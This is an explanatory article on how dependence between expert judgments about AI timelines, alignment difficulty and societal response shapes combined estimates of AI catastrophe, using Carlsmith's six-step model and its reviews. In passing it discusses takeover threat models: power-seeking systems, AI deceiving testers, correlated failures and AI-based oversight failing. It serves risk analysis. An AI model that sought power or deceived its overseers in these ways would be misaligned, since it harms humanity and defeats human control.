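# How beliefs about AI timelines, alignment difficulty and catastrophe depend on one another in elicited risk estimates

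## What is being combined, and three ways the parts can be linked

Researchers estimate catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) by asking experts and forecasters for their judgments. They can't calculate it from past cases, as an insurer can with house fires, because there are no past cases of AI wiping out humanity. Risk analysts call this method elicitation, and a probability or date obtained this way is an elicited estimate. People who work on AI often call the overall probability of catastrophe "p(doom)".

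A risk estimate like this usually rests on several narrower judgments: when advanced AI arrives, how fast it then improves, how hard it is to control, whether smaller accidents come first, and how people respond to them. Some researchers ask forecasters only for the overall estimate, while others ask for the narrower judgments and combine them. The combined estimate then depends heavily on how the judgments are related. For example, a forecaster who expects AI early may therefore expect the world to be unready for it. If an analyst multiplies that forecaster's answers as if they were independent, the result can be a total the forecaster would reject.

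### The judgments

A timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when a defined level of AI arrives, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by a later one. Survey researchers often use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), an analysis written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model with reasonable accuracy what gaining power over people would achieve. AI could pass this second threshold while humans still did many other jobs better, so one person can hold quite different timelines for the two without contradiction.

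Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Carlsmith distinguishes it from related ideas that people tend to confuse with it. A takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous (much faster than expected from past trends). It can also be fast without one company or AI system getting far ahead of the rest, and without any system improving itself. A respondent who takes "fast takeoff" to mean a single AI system racing ahead is answering a narrower question than the one asked.

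Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to build advanced AI that reliably does what its developers intend. The question can be absolute (can engineers do it at all?) or relative. Carlsmith's argument uses the relative version: is it much harder to build a system that will not seek power against its developers' wishes than one that will but looks attractive enough to deploy? What counts as attractive enough depends on testing, legal liability and competition, so this "technical" judgment is partly about society.

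A warning shot is a visible AI-caused harm or near miss, short of catastrophe, that could change beliefs and policy. Carlsmith uses the term more narrowly, for cases where a comparatively weak system with some strategic understanding tries to gain power and people catch and correct it. Societal response is whatever governments, companies and the public then do, including recalling a product, banning a class of systems or doing nothing.

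Catastrophe here means human extinction or permanent, severe human disempowerment caused by AI, though studies define it differently. Two people with the same view of the future will give different estimates if one counts only extinction and the other also counts a world in which humans survive with no say in what happens. Carlsmith treats the disempowerment of nearly all humans as one step in his argument, and a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to civilisation as a further step. He separates them because someone might think that the AI systems in charge would create a good future.

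### Marginal, conditional and joint probability

For example, *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018) describes a Dutch exercise in which engineers wanted to know how the duration of rain in Rotterdam is related to its amount, because extreme rainfall threatens tunnels and roads. Here, a spell of rain counts as long if it lasts more than four hours and heavy if it drops more than six millimetres. About one spell in twenty is long, and about the same share are heavy.

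Take 2,000 spells. About 100 are long and about 100 are heavy, so each property has a marginal probability of 5%, which is its probability with no regard to the other. Now look only at the 100 long spells and suppose, to pick a number for illustration, that 40 of them are also heavy. Then the conditional probability of heavy rain given long rain is 40%. The joint probability, that a spell is both long and heavy, is 40 out of 2,000, or 2%. The three are tied together by a rule that always holds:

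P(long and heavy) = P(long) × P(heavy | long) = 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02

The vertical bar means "given". Multiplying the two marginals gives the probability of both properties only when they are independent, that is, when learning that a spell was long doesn't change the chance of heavy rain. Otherwise they are dependent, and the product can be too low or too high. Here it is too low, because 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or five spells out of 2,000, when there are in fact forty. If long spells were mostly drizzle, it would be too high.

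The same applies to AI. "What is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070?" is a joint question, since advanced AI has to arrive by then and things have to go wrong afterwards. "What is the chance of catastrophe, given that advanced AI arrives?" is conditional, and the same person will normally give a higher answer to it. Carlsmith says this is true of his own estimate for 2070. His argument is a staged model, which multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Done properly, this is the rain formula with more terms, and it doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

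It is difficult to get people to supply the right numbers. Among the known errors in this kind of work, Werner and colleagues list confusing joint with conditional probabilities and confusing a conditional probability with its inverse, so that a person asked for the chance of X given Y supplies the chance of Y given X. The second mistake is easy to make about AI. A forecaster may believe that most catastrophes would happen in worlds where AI came early, and also that most worlds where AI came early would turn out fine. These beliefs are compatible, but only the second answers the question "How likely is catastrophe if AI comes early?"

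### Three kinds of link

When someone remarks that AI timelines and AI risk "are correlated", the remark can mean at least three things.

A statement that the parts are linked may be a claim about the world. If advanced AI comes early, researchers will have had fewer years to work on alignment and legislators fewer years to write rules. Carlsmith describes the same mechanism for takeoff speed: other things equal, a faster rise in capabilities leaves less time to learn from failures and put fixes in place, and it turns a lead of a few months into a larger advantage in power. This kind of link is dependence in the world, and it would hold whatever anybody believed about it. Its overall direction has to be determined from evidence, because some mechanisms may work the other way. For example, AI that arrives soon will probably be more like today's systems, so researchers could learn more about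 it by experimenting on them.

The remark may instead concern one person's uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster does not know whether scaling up today's machine-learning methods is enough to produce advanced AI. If it is, advanced AI arrives sooner, and it comes from a training process that Carlsmith expects to make full alignment harder, because the process selects systems by their measured behaviour while developers neither directly control nor understand the systems' objectives. So if she learned that the methods are enough, she would revise both her timeline and her view of alignment difficulty. Her two beliefs are dependent because the same unknown bears on both, even if neither timing nor difficulty affects the other. Werner and colleagues define dependence this way, as a property of an expert's belief, and add that another expert with different knowledge may not share it.

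Engineers who assess nuclear plants have separate names for these two links. They call dependence in the world a common-cause failure, as when a flood knocks out both a pump and its backup. *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports such events in virtually all complex systems that rely on redundancy. The second link arises when an analyst uses the same pool of records to estimate the failure rates of several valves. Even if the valves fail independently, the analyst's errors are correlated, because if the records understate the rate for one valve, they understate it for all. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, calls this state-of-knowledge correlation; another name for it is epistemic correlation.

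The third kind of link is correlation across respondents, in which people who give higher numbers on one survey question tend to give higher numbers on another, or lower numbers if the correlation is negative. This may happen because some respondents share an outlook or have read the same things. It may also happen because some respondents habitually give large numbers to every alarming question, or interpret the word "catastrophe" broadly.

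Survey data mostly supply this last kind of link, and the others cannot be inferred from it. Suppose two people each give a probability that alignment proves very hard and a probability that society responds badly. The optimist says 10% to both and the pessimist says 50% to both, so the answers are perfectly correlated across the two respondents. But suppose also that each person regards the two questions as unrelated, so that learning the answer to one would not change their probability for the other. Then neither person's beliefs about the two questions depend on each other, which we could not learn from these data because they include no answers to conditional questions.

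Because each respondent treats the questions as independent, the optimist's joint probability is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% and the pessimist's is 0.50 × 0.50 = 25%, which average to 13%. Averaging the answers first gives 30% for each question, and multiplying those averages gives only 9%. The pooled forecast of 13% therefore contains dependence that neither respondent believed in, and the gap of four percentage points is the covariance of their answers. Werner and colleagues note that averaging the judgments of experts who all regard two quantities as independent need not preserve the independence. An analyst who does not know which respondent to trust has an uncertainty that affects both questions, and the 13% legitimately takes account of it. But the dependence then belongs to the analyst's uncertainty, and neither respondent has reported it.

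The inference also fails in the other direction. A hundred people could all answer 30% to both questions, and all raise their second answer to 60% if they learned that the first event had happened. Each person's beliefs would be strongly dependent, but there would be no correlation across respondents because everyone gave the same answers.

A link between people's beliefs also doesn't establish that the same link exists in the world. If a hundred forecasters agree that AI arriving early makes failure more likely because they all read the same essay, their agreement adds little to the essay's evidence. Respondents can also leave a real mechanism out of their estimates. Carlsmith worries that this happens in multi-step arguments such as his own, because people may find it hard to imagine properly updating on the earlier steps and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are.

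Each link therefore needs different evidence. Evidence for dependence in the world comes from causal arguments and history, such as how long companies and legislatures have taken to react to earlier accidents. To learn how one person's beliefs depend on one another, a researcher has to ask them the same question twice, once plainly and once under a supposition ("now assume that AI arrives by 2035"). A researcher who has only ordinary survey answers can compute the correlation across respondents but can't establish the other two links.

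### Who gives the numbers, and why nobody can grade them yet

Researchers have mostly elicited risk estimates from machine-learning authors, AI safety specialists and trained generalist forecasters. Machine-learning authors have published at the field's main conferences. They know how the systems work, but many have had no special reason to study extinction. AI safety specialists have studied it, often for years. Generalist forecasters, the best of whom are called "superforecasters", earned their reputation through accurate forecasts on questions that resolved fairly soon, in areas such as politics and economics. Some surveys group respondents slightly differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) separated academics, industry engineers and safety researchers.

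Werner and colleagues distinguish substantive expertise, which is knowledge of the subject, from normative expertise, which is skill with probability. Machine-learning authors and safety specialists can claim substantive expertise, while generalist forecasters can claim normative expertise. However, it is unclear who has substantive expertise about an event that has never happened. Selection is also a problem, because people who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of studying it. Carlsmith says that he and the people he discusses these questions with most are heavily selected for being concerned. In Field's survey, most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme. Some of the agreement within such groups may reflect how their members came to be in them.

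We can't choose between the groups by their track records on catastrophe, because they have none. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, describe a scoring rule as a numerical grade for a probability based on what was observed, and calibration as statistical accuracy over observed events. Both require outcomes, and calibration requires many. A thousand people who estimate the chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 are all forecasting the same event, so even if someone survives to grade them in 2070, there will be only one outcome to grade them on.

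Survival would also be very weak evidence for a 5% estimate of catastrophe over a 20% estimate. The first forecaster gave survival a probability of 95% and the second gave it 80%, so survival would favour the first by a ratio of 0.95 to 0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. Conditional estimates are harder to check, because a forecast of catastrophe given HLMI can be scored only if HLMI arrives.

Some of the component judgments are easier to test. A timeline that puts most of its probability before a certain year looks bad if that year passes without the predicted AI, and forecasts about near-term capabilities or accidents resolve quickly. Analysts in other fields also include test questions to which they know the answers and the experts do not, then give more weight to the experts who do well. Applying this method to AI assumes that experts who are accurate about next year will also be accurate about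 extinction, which nobody can yet test. Analysts can already test whether a person's answers are coherent. Her probability that AI arrives by 2050 and causes a catastrophe must not exceed her probability that it arrives by 2050, and it should equal that probability multiplied by her probability of catastrophe given arrival by 2050. Answers that fail either check contain a mistake, but passing both does not show that they are accurate.

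## How dependence changes a combined probability

A forecaster may still be unsure of her answers even if they pass both checks. She might put the chance that alignment fails at 90% if one theory of machine learning is right and at 10% if a rival theory is right, without knowing which to believe. Statisticians treat such a probability as an uncertain quantity with its own average. When an analyst multiplies several of these quantities, the average of the product can differ greatly from the product of the averages.

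### Two steps that must both happen

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. Let X be the probability of the first step, and let Y be the probability of the second once the first has happened. If a forecaster knew X and Y, she would multiply them to get the probability that both steps happen. Since she doesn't, she needs the average of XY over all the pairs of values she considers possible, weighting each pair by how likely she thinks it is. This average is the expected value of XY, written E[XY].

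The covariance of X and Y measures whether they tend to be high together. It is the average of (X − E[X])(Y − E[Y]), which is positive when above-average values of X usually come with above-average values of Y. Multiplying out the brackets and averaging each term gives E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], so:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

Multiplying the averages therefore gives the wrong answer by exactly the covariance.

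Now let X and Y each be either 90% or 10%, with equal chance, so each averages 50%. If they are independent, the four equally likely combinations have products of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%. If they are fully positively correlated, both are 90% or both are 10%, and the products of 81% and 1% average 41%. If they are fully negatively correlated, one is always 90% when the other is 10%, and the product is always 9%. In the two correlated cases, the average differs from 25% by the covariance, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 when the correlation is positive and −0.16 when it is negative.

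Two steps that each have a 50% chance could have a combined probability above 41% if they were more closely linked than in the example. There, the two probabilities rise and fall together from one theory to another, but within each theory the steps are independent. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, gives limits that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935. If two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. For two events at 50%, the combined probability can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. An analyst who is confident only that the dependence is positive can raise the lower limit to the product, 25%.

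A correlation coefficient determines the combined probability only if the analyst also says which kind of correlation it is. Ferson and colleagues consider two events with probabilities of 29% and 22% and a correlation of 0.2. The chance that both happen is 10.1% under one standard definition of correlation and 7.0% under another, compared with 6.4% if the events are independent.

### More steps

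The ratio of the correlated figure to the independent one, shown in the last column, grows quickly as steps are added. Each step's probability is again either 90% or 10%, with equal chance.

| Steps | Independent | Fully positively correlated | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 41% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 6.25% | 32.8% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 1.56% | 26.6% | 17 |
| 10 | 0.098% | 17.4% | 179 |

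If the steps are independent, a six-step catastrophe requires six things to go wrong separately, but under full correlation it depends mostly on whether the world is the dangerous kind, in which all six steps happen 53% of the time. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, which is about the length at which dependence starts to matter a great deal. Negative correlation can't build up across steps in the same way, because if the second step has the opposite outcome to the first, and the third has the opposite outcome to the second, then the third has the same outcome as the first.

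The same problem arises in nuclear risk assessment. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a system that fails only if both of its parallel valves fail to open. The analyst estimates both failure probabilities from the same data, with a mean of 0.0015. Squaring the mean gives 2.3 failures per million demands. Allowing for the state-of-knowledge correlation between the two estimates gives 6.0 per million, 2.7 times as many.

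The error grows with the analyst's uncertainty. When two steps share one uncertain probability, the true average of their combined probability is the squared mean multiplied by 1 + (standard deviation ÷ mean)². For the valves, the standard deviation is about 1.3 times the mean. Drouin and colleagues warn that the error is especially large when more than two events are correlated or the spread is wide. Elicited estimates of AI risk often have both features.

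They also describe how assuming independence can lead analysts to leave out combinations of failures that belong in a reactor model. A model may contain a huge number of possible combinations, so analysts commonly discard those whose frequency falls below a cutoff. Calculating the frequencies as though the failures were independent can wrongly put some combinations below it. Anyone who dismisses an AI scenario with many steps because the product of their probabilities looks tiny risks making the same mistake.

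### All of the steps, or any of the routes

So far positive correlation has raised the risk, but only because every step had to happen. The effect reverses when any one of several events would be enough. For two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

so with the separate probabilities fixed, whatever correlation adds to the chance of both it takes away from the chance of at least one. Suppose there are two separate routes to disaster, each with a probability of 90% or 10%. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is 75% if the probabilities are independent, 59% if they are fully positively correlated and 91% if they are fully negatively correlated. Positive correlation piles the disasters into the same possible worlds, which leaves more worlds with none.

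Most serious models include both steps that must all occur and alternative routes to disaster. Suppose there are two routes, each requiring two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. If all four probabilities are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 44%. Making the probabilities within each route fully correlated raises it to 65%. Making them fully correlated across routes as well lowers it to 49%. Correlation between AI risks therefore doesn't necessarily raise the total, because correlation between routes lowers it.

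Any one safeguard may be enough to prevent a disaster, but a disaster requires all of them to fail, so the failures combine like steps, and positive correlation between them makes disaster more likely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this to technical safety research. It examines how far different safety techniques share failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The paper tentatively concludes that many failure modes are shared, although the techniques differ notably, and recommends giving special weight to research on techniques that fail under different conditions. The analysis is exploratory and theoretical, so it gives a reason to expect joint failures but does not measure how often they would occur.

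### The chain rule and how people misuse it

The formula from the rain example extends exactly to longer chains of dependent steps. For three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The chain rule states that P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). By definition, P(B | A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C | A and B) is P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B), so the right-hand side cancels to P(A and B and C). The rule holds for any events, however dependent, as long as the probability that A and B both occur is not zero.

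Multiplication is exact if the forecaster gives each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The covariance formula shows the error that comes from multiplying probabilities given without that assumption. In the positively correlated example, the first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, her probability that she lives in the dangerous world should rise from 50% to 90%. Her probability for the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and the probability of both steps is 50% × 82% = 41%. For a third step she should say 89%. If she instead says 50% each time, she has ignored what the earlier steps would tell her, and her total for two steps comes out at 25%. The analyst could not detect this mistake from the answer "50%" alone.

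Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, suggests that dependence may raise the risk estimated from a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. In their model, humanity survives if any of four layers of protection holds: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, the systems' goals turn out to be safe, or people can detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones failed, the risk of destruction is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. Grossi argues that the last 50% is too low, because much of the oversight of powerful AI would probably rely on other AI, which would not work if alignment had already failed. He assumes that half of successful oversight would rely on AI in this way, which raises the last layer's chance of failure to 75% and the total risk to 9.4%. The total rises to 10.4% if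 a ban, which has also failed by that point, is counted as another, crude form of oversight.

Grossi's numbers are shaky because they rest on splitting probability evenly between options when there is no reason to favour any, a principle he concedes is controversial. They also don't quite fit together. If AI-based oversight works exactly when alignment succeeds, it should have the same 50% chance as alignment, but Grossi's split gives it 25%. Still, he is right that anyone who assigns 50% to the last layer must first have excluded every method that depends on an earlier layer.

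Some conditions are even harder to imagine. Grossi describes a world in which humanity tries to ban advanced AI, research loses its funding, and a powerful system emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. Methods for controlling it would then be out of date. A respondent who is asked about oversight "given that the ban failed" has to account for worlds like this one, where the attempted ban made things worse.

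Analysts make the other common error when they average the answers to each question separately and then multiply the averages. This gives the wrong total even if both respondents answer every conditional question perfectly, because it keeps their weights equal throughout. In the earlier example, the optimist answered 10% to both questions and the pessimist answered 50%, so this method gives 30% × 30% = 9%. But if the first event happens, an analyst who began by trusting them equally should now give the pessimist five-sixths of the weight, because the pessimist thought the event five times as likely. The pooled probability of the second event is then 43%, and the total is 30% × 43% = 13%.

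Keeping each person's answers together avoids this. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) do so for models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They repeatedly draw values for all the risk factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance that an attack succeeds, from one expert's estimates at a time, and only then combine the results across experts. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), adds that keeping the same experts throughout has a practical benefit, because estimating some of a model's parameters helps people estimate the rest. Neither practice is enough to capture dependence within one expert's uncertainty, because an expert who gives a separate range for each factor has not said whether the factors would be high together.

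Analysts can ask experts about dependence directly by building a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to those it depends on, with conditional probabilities attached. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for making dependence explicit, since simpler models often treat variables as independent or only weakly correlated. But the networks require many judgments. An event that depends on five yes-or-no variables can need 32 conditional probabilities, and the paper notes that experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated ones.

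### Spread alone cannot lower the mean

It is tempting to think that uncertainty about each step must reduce the total, since one very low value anywhere in the chain is enough to make the product small. For the ordinary average this is false if the steps are independent. Let X take the values xᵢ with probabilities pᵢ, and let Y take the values yⱼ with probabilities qⱼ. Independence means that the pair (xᵢ, yⱼ) has probability pᵢqⱼ, so:

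E[XY] = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢyⱼpᵢqⱼ = (Σᵢ xᵢpᵢ)(Σⱼ yⱼqⱼ) = E[X]E[Y]

The same argument holds for three or more factors, however wide their distributions are. Two independent steps give a mean combined probability of 25% whether each is exactly 50%, equally likely to be 90% or 10%, or equally likely to be certain or impossible. Deng (2018) reports that when nuclear analysts leave out the correlation that comes from shared data, they often find that a single calculation from the mean inputs roughly matches the mean of a full simulation.

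If someone adds uncertainty to a model with independent steps, leaves the means unchanged and reports a lower risk, they have changed which average they report. Three averages are in common use. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the values divided by how many there are. The median is the middle value. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n values.

The four equally likely products, 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, have an arithmetic mean of 25%, but their median and geometric mean are both 9%. With six such steps, the arithmetic mean is 1.56% and the other two are 0.07%. The spread makes the typical scenario much safer and a few scenarios much more dangerous, but leaves the overall chance of catastrophe unchanged.

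The geometric mean of probabilities also doesn't change with correlation. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not the quantities are dependent. In the two-step example, the geometric mean is 9% under independence and under full positive or negative correlation, while the arithmetic mean ranges from 9% to 41%.

Forecasters who favour geometric averaging usually apply it to odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. (They also call this averaging the log odds.) This version does respond to correlation, but weakly, with full positive correlation raising the result from 12.5% to 17%.

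### Which average to report

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean of probabilities, and many of the counterarguments appear in the discussion below it. If two experts give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 3.2%.

One argument for the arithmetic mean is that 5.5% is the probability if one expert is right and nobody knows which. Another is that it keeps the probabilities of all possible outcomes adding up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, each outcome should get a third, which is what the arithmetic mean gives. Averaging the log odds gives each outcome 32.5%, and these add up to only 97.5%. A commenter replies that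 one can rescale the figures to add up to 100%, but the essay's author answers that the forecast for the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone asked about the other two.

The essay also argues that if one expert puts the probability of a disaster at 3% and another at one in a billion, a decision should depend mainly on the possibility that the first has good reasons, because expected harm is proportional to probability. When the estimates are pooled on the log-odds scale, however, a single extremely low answer can pull the combined probability arbitrarily close to zero.

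The critics' best evidence is that other methods have been more accurate than the arithmetic mean. One critic says that averaging log odds, or taking the median, far outperforms it on the questions he cares about, and another says that data from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, show the same for single yes-or-no questions. The second critic's simulation gives a plausible reason. In it, experts watch the same process but stop at different times. Those who watch longest tend to have the most extreme forecasts and also know the most, so a method that gives extreme forecasts more influence does better. The arithmetic mean can also go badly wrong when one person is confused. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in a hundred million and a tenth says one in ten, the mean is about one in a hundred.

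Both sides have a point, because they are mostly discussing different problems. Within one analyst's model, the values being averaged are rival descriptions of the world, each with a probability attached. If there is an even chance of living in a world with an 81% risk or in one with a 1% risk, the risk is 41%. This follows from the rules of probability, so no forecasting track record could overturn it. How to pool different people's forecasts is less clear, because the forecasts may rest on shared evidence, separate evidence or a misreading of the question, and the numbers alone don't show which. The essay gives a case where neither average works. Two experts start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence against a claim and moves to 25%. Someone with both pieces of evidence should say 10%. The accuracy results also come only from questions that have resolved.

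American nuclear regulators chose the arithmetic mean for comparing plants with the regulators' safety goals. Drouin and colleagues explain that the mean reflects the whole distribution, whereas the median is only the middle value. In typical reactor studies the mean falls at around the 70th to 80th percentile, so most of the distribution lies below it. A median is still useful for describing what a typical respondent believes, but multiplying the median answers to successive questions does not generally give the median of the respondents' combined probabilities.

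Analysts pooling several people's estimates should average their final combined probabilities, whichever type of average they choose. For the optimist's 1% and the pessimist's 25%, the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 5.5%, and the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 13%.

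## Risk models that multiply elicited steps

Carlsmith gave a probability to each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. His argument covers the period to 2070 and concerns AI systems he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | All steps so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
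| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

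The first number is his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on work by colleagues at Open Philanthropy. He doesn't defend it in the paper and invites readers to substitute their own. He set the second at 80% because he expects planning and strategic awareness to help with many tasks that people want AI to do. The remaining 20% is mostly for a future in which collections of narrow, specialised systems do those tasks instead.

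Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But he gives step three only 40% because a system only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it actually meets, which developers can partly control. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many bad systems before release, unless they deceive the testers. Step four gets a higher number because it assumes the earlier steps hold. If misaligned systems are tempting and profitable, somebody will probably deploy one, but companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid a mistake that costs as much as six Hurricane Katrinas.

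The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that skip a step, for example because someone builds APS systems out of scientific curiosity despite weak incentives. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve power-seeking AI, such as those in which AI gives the wrong people power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives modellers some reason to keep these risks separate. It argues that misalignment, harmful human use and competitive deployment can interact, but that this doesn't justify combining them in one universal risk equation.

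In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new numbers for the steps.

His 5% estimate was unstable. Changing the premises from low to high values moved the total from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. Using high values for every step assumes that the steps are all high together. Drawing values at random from a range for each step narrowed the spread a little, but he notes that this method misses certain correlations. Leaving them out affects the average as well as the spread, because positive covariance raises the mean of a product.

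An appendix to the paper has a shorter version with three steps: 65% for feasibility, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for catastrophe, or about 4.6% in all. The 35% is lower than the 40% in the long version because it doesn't assume strong incentives. Without them, Carlsmith says, a misaligned system is less likely to look worth deploying. Together, the two versions imply that alignment difficulty has only a 15% chance without strong incentives, a figure he never states. He gives it a 40% chance with strong incentives and a 35% chance overall, and he gives strong incentives an 80% chance, so 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. These are rough figures, but they suggest that his beliefs about incentives and alignment difficulty are strongly dependent, which the 80% and the 40% alone don't show.

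### Where the reviewers part

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the paper and asked the reviewers for their own numbers. Twelve reviewers gave totals ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The highest came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about alignment. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares used the three-step version and then jotted down numbers for all six steps.

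Including his, there are ten complete sets of answers. Averaging the answers at each step and then multiplying the averages gives 7.6%. Multiplying each person's answers and then averaging the ten results gives 17%. The second figure is more than twice the first because people who gave a high number at one step tended to give high numbers at others.

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment are most clearly correlated, at 0.84 across the eleven reviewers who gave a number for both. Reviewers who thought APS systems more likely by 2070 also tended to think alignment harder. That correlation is 0.58, but it rises to 0.90 without one reviewer who put alignment difficulty at 0.1%. A sample this sensitive to one person is too small to establish a general pattern. Not every reviewer gave consistently high or consistently low estimates. One anonymous reviewer gave 80% for alignment difficulty, 10%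 for trillion-dollar damage, and 90% for disempowerment if the damage occurred.

These are all correlations across respondents. Comparing Soares with Aschenbrenner (2021) may help explain them. Aschenbrenner's total, in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, was 0.5%.

| Step | Aschenbrenner | Soares | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 25% | 85% | 3.4 |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.3 |
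| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 2.3 |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 95% | 1.5 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| 6. Catastrophe | 50% | 100% | 2.0 |
| All six | 0.5% | 69% | 133 |

Aschenbrenner gave the same numbers as Carlsmith for steps two, three and four. Aschenbrenner and Soares disagree about timing, but that explains only a small part of the gap between their estimates. If both assumed that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, Aschenbrenner's estimate would be 2% and Soares's would be 81%. They disagree most about step five.

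Aschenbrenner expects APS systems to appear in a world where rivals already have plenty of other capable AI. He argues that competition already keeps states and companies with objectionable aims in check. He thinks a takeover would require either one system that improves too fast for anything else to compete, or many systems that fail in the same way and deceive people together for years. He finds the second especially implausible because he doubts the American and Chinese militaries would hand control to the same AI. His 50% at step six reflects a further hope that any AI systems that escaped correction would have values that were only subtly wrong, or even better than ours.

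Carlsmith replied to Aschenbrenner that AI systems could hold each other in check while humans lost out to all of them, just as humans compete with one another while chimpanzees remain at our mercy. He also challenged the idea that so many systems would be unlikely to fail together. If nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one, and the systems don't have to conspire. This is the reactor engineers' common-cause failure, but within a single step. Aschenbrenner's 20% therefore depends partly on how far the failures of different AI systems are linked, which no calculation across the six steps would reveal.

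Soares thinks an AI system's capabilities rise sharply once its thinking reaches a certain quality. He therefore expects few systems to be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to kill everyone, so the fourth step leads almost automatically to the fifth. He also doubts that society would learn from a smaller disaster. His estimate of the danger also depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, where AGI means AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. When Carlsmith asked about AGI arriving after 2070, Soares answered that the odds would be much better.

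### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares objected to the method as well as the numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had earlier described what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people break an event into many steps and end up with a probability that is much too low. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his main points. People overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps. Above all, they don't update enough on the earlier steps having happened, even when they know they should.

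Yudkowsky's example was the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver judged the later stages using the opinion of Trump he already held. Silver should have used the opinion he would hold after watching Trump get through all the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's estimates an egregious case of the fallacy, which prompted Kaufman's reply. The estimate concerned cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that someone can revive them. Kaufman answered that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he thought reviving someone as a computer simulation was unlikely to be too expensive, because a civilisation that had got that far would probably have very cheap computing. But he accepted that it is really hard to adjust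 one's beliefs to a string of imagined surprises as though one had seen them happen, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

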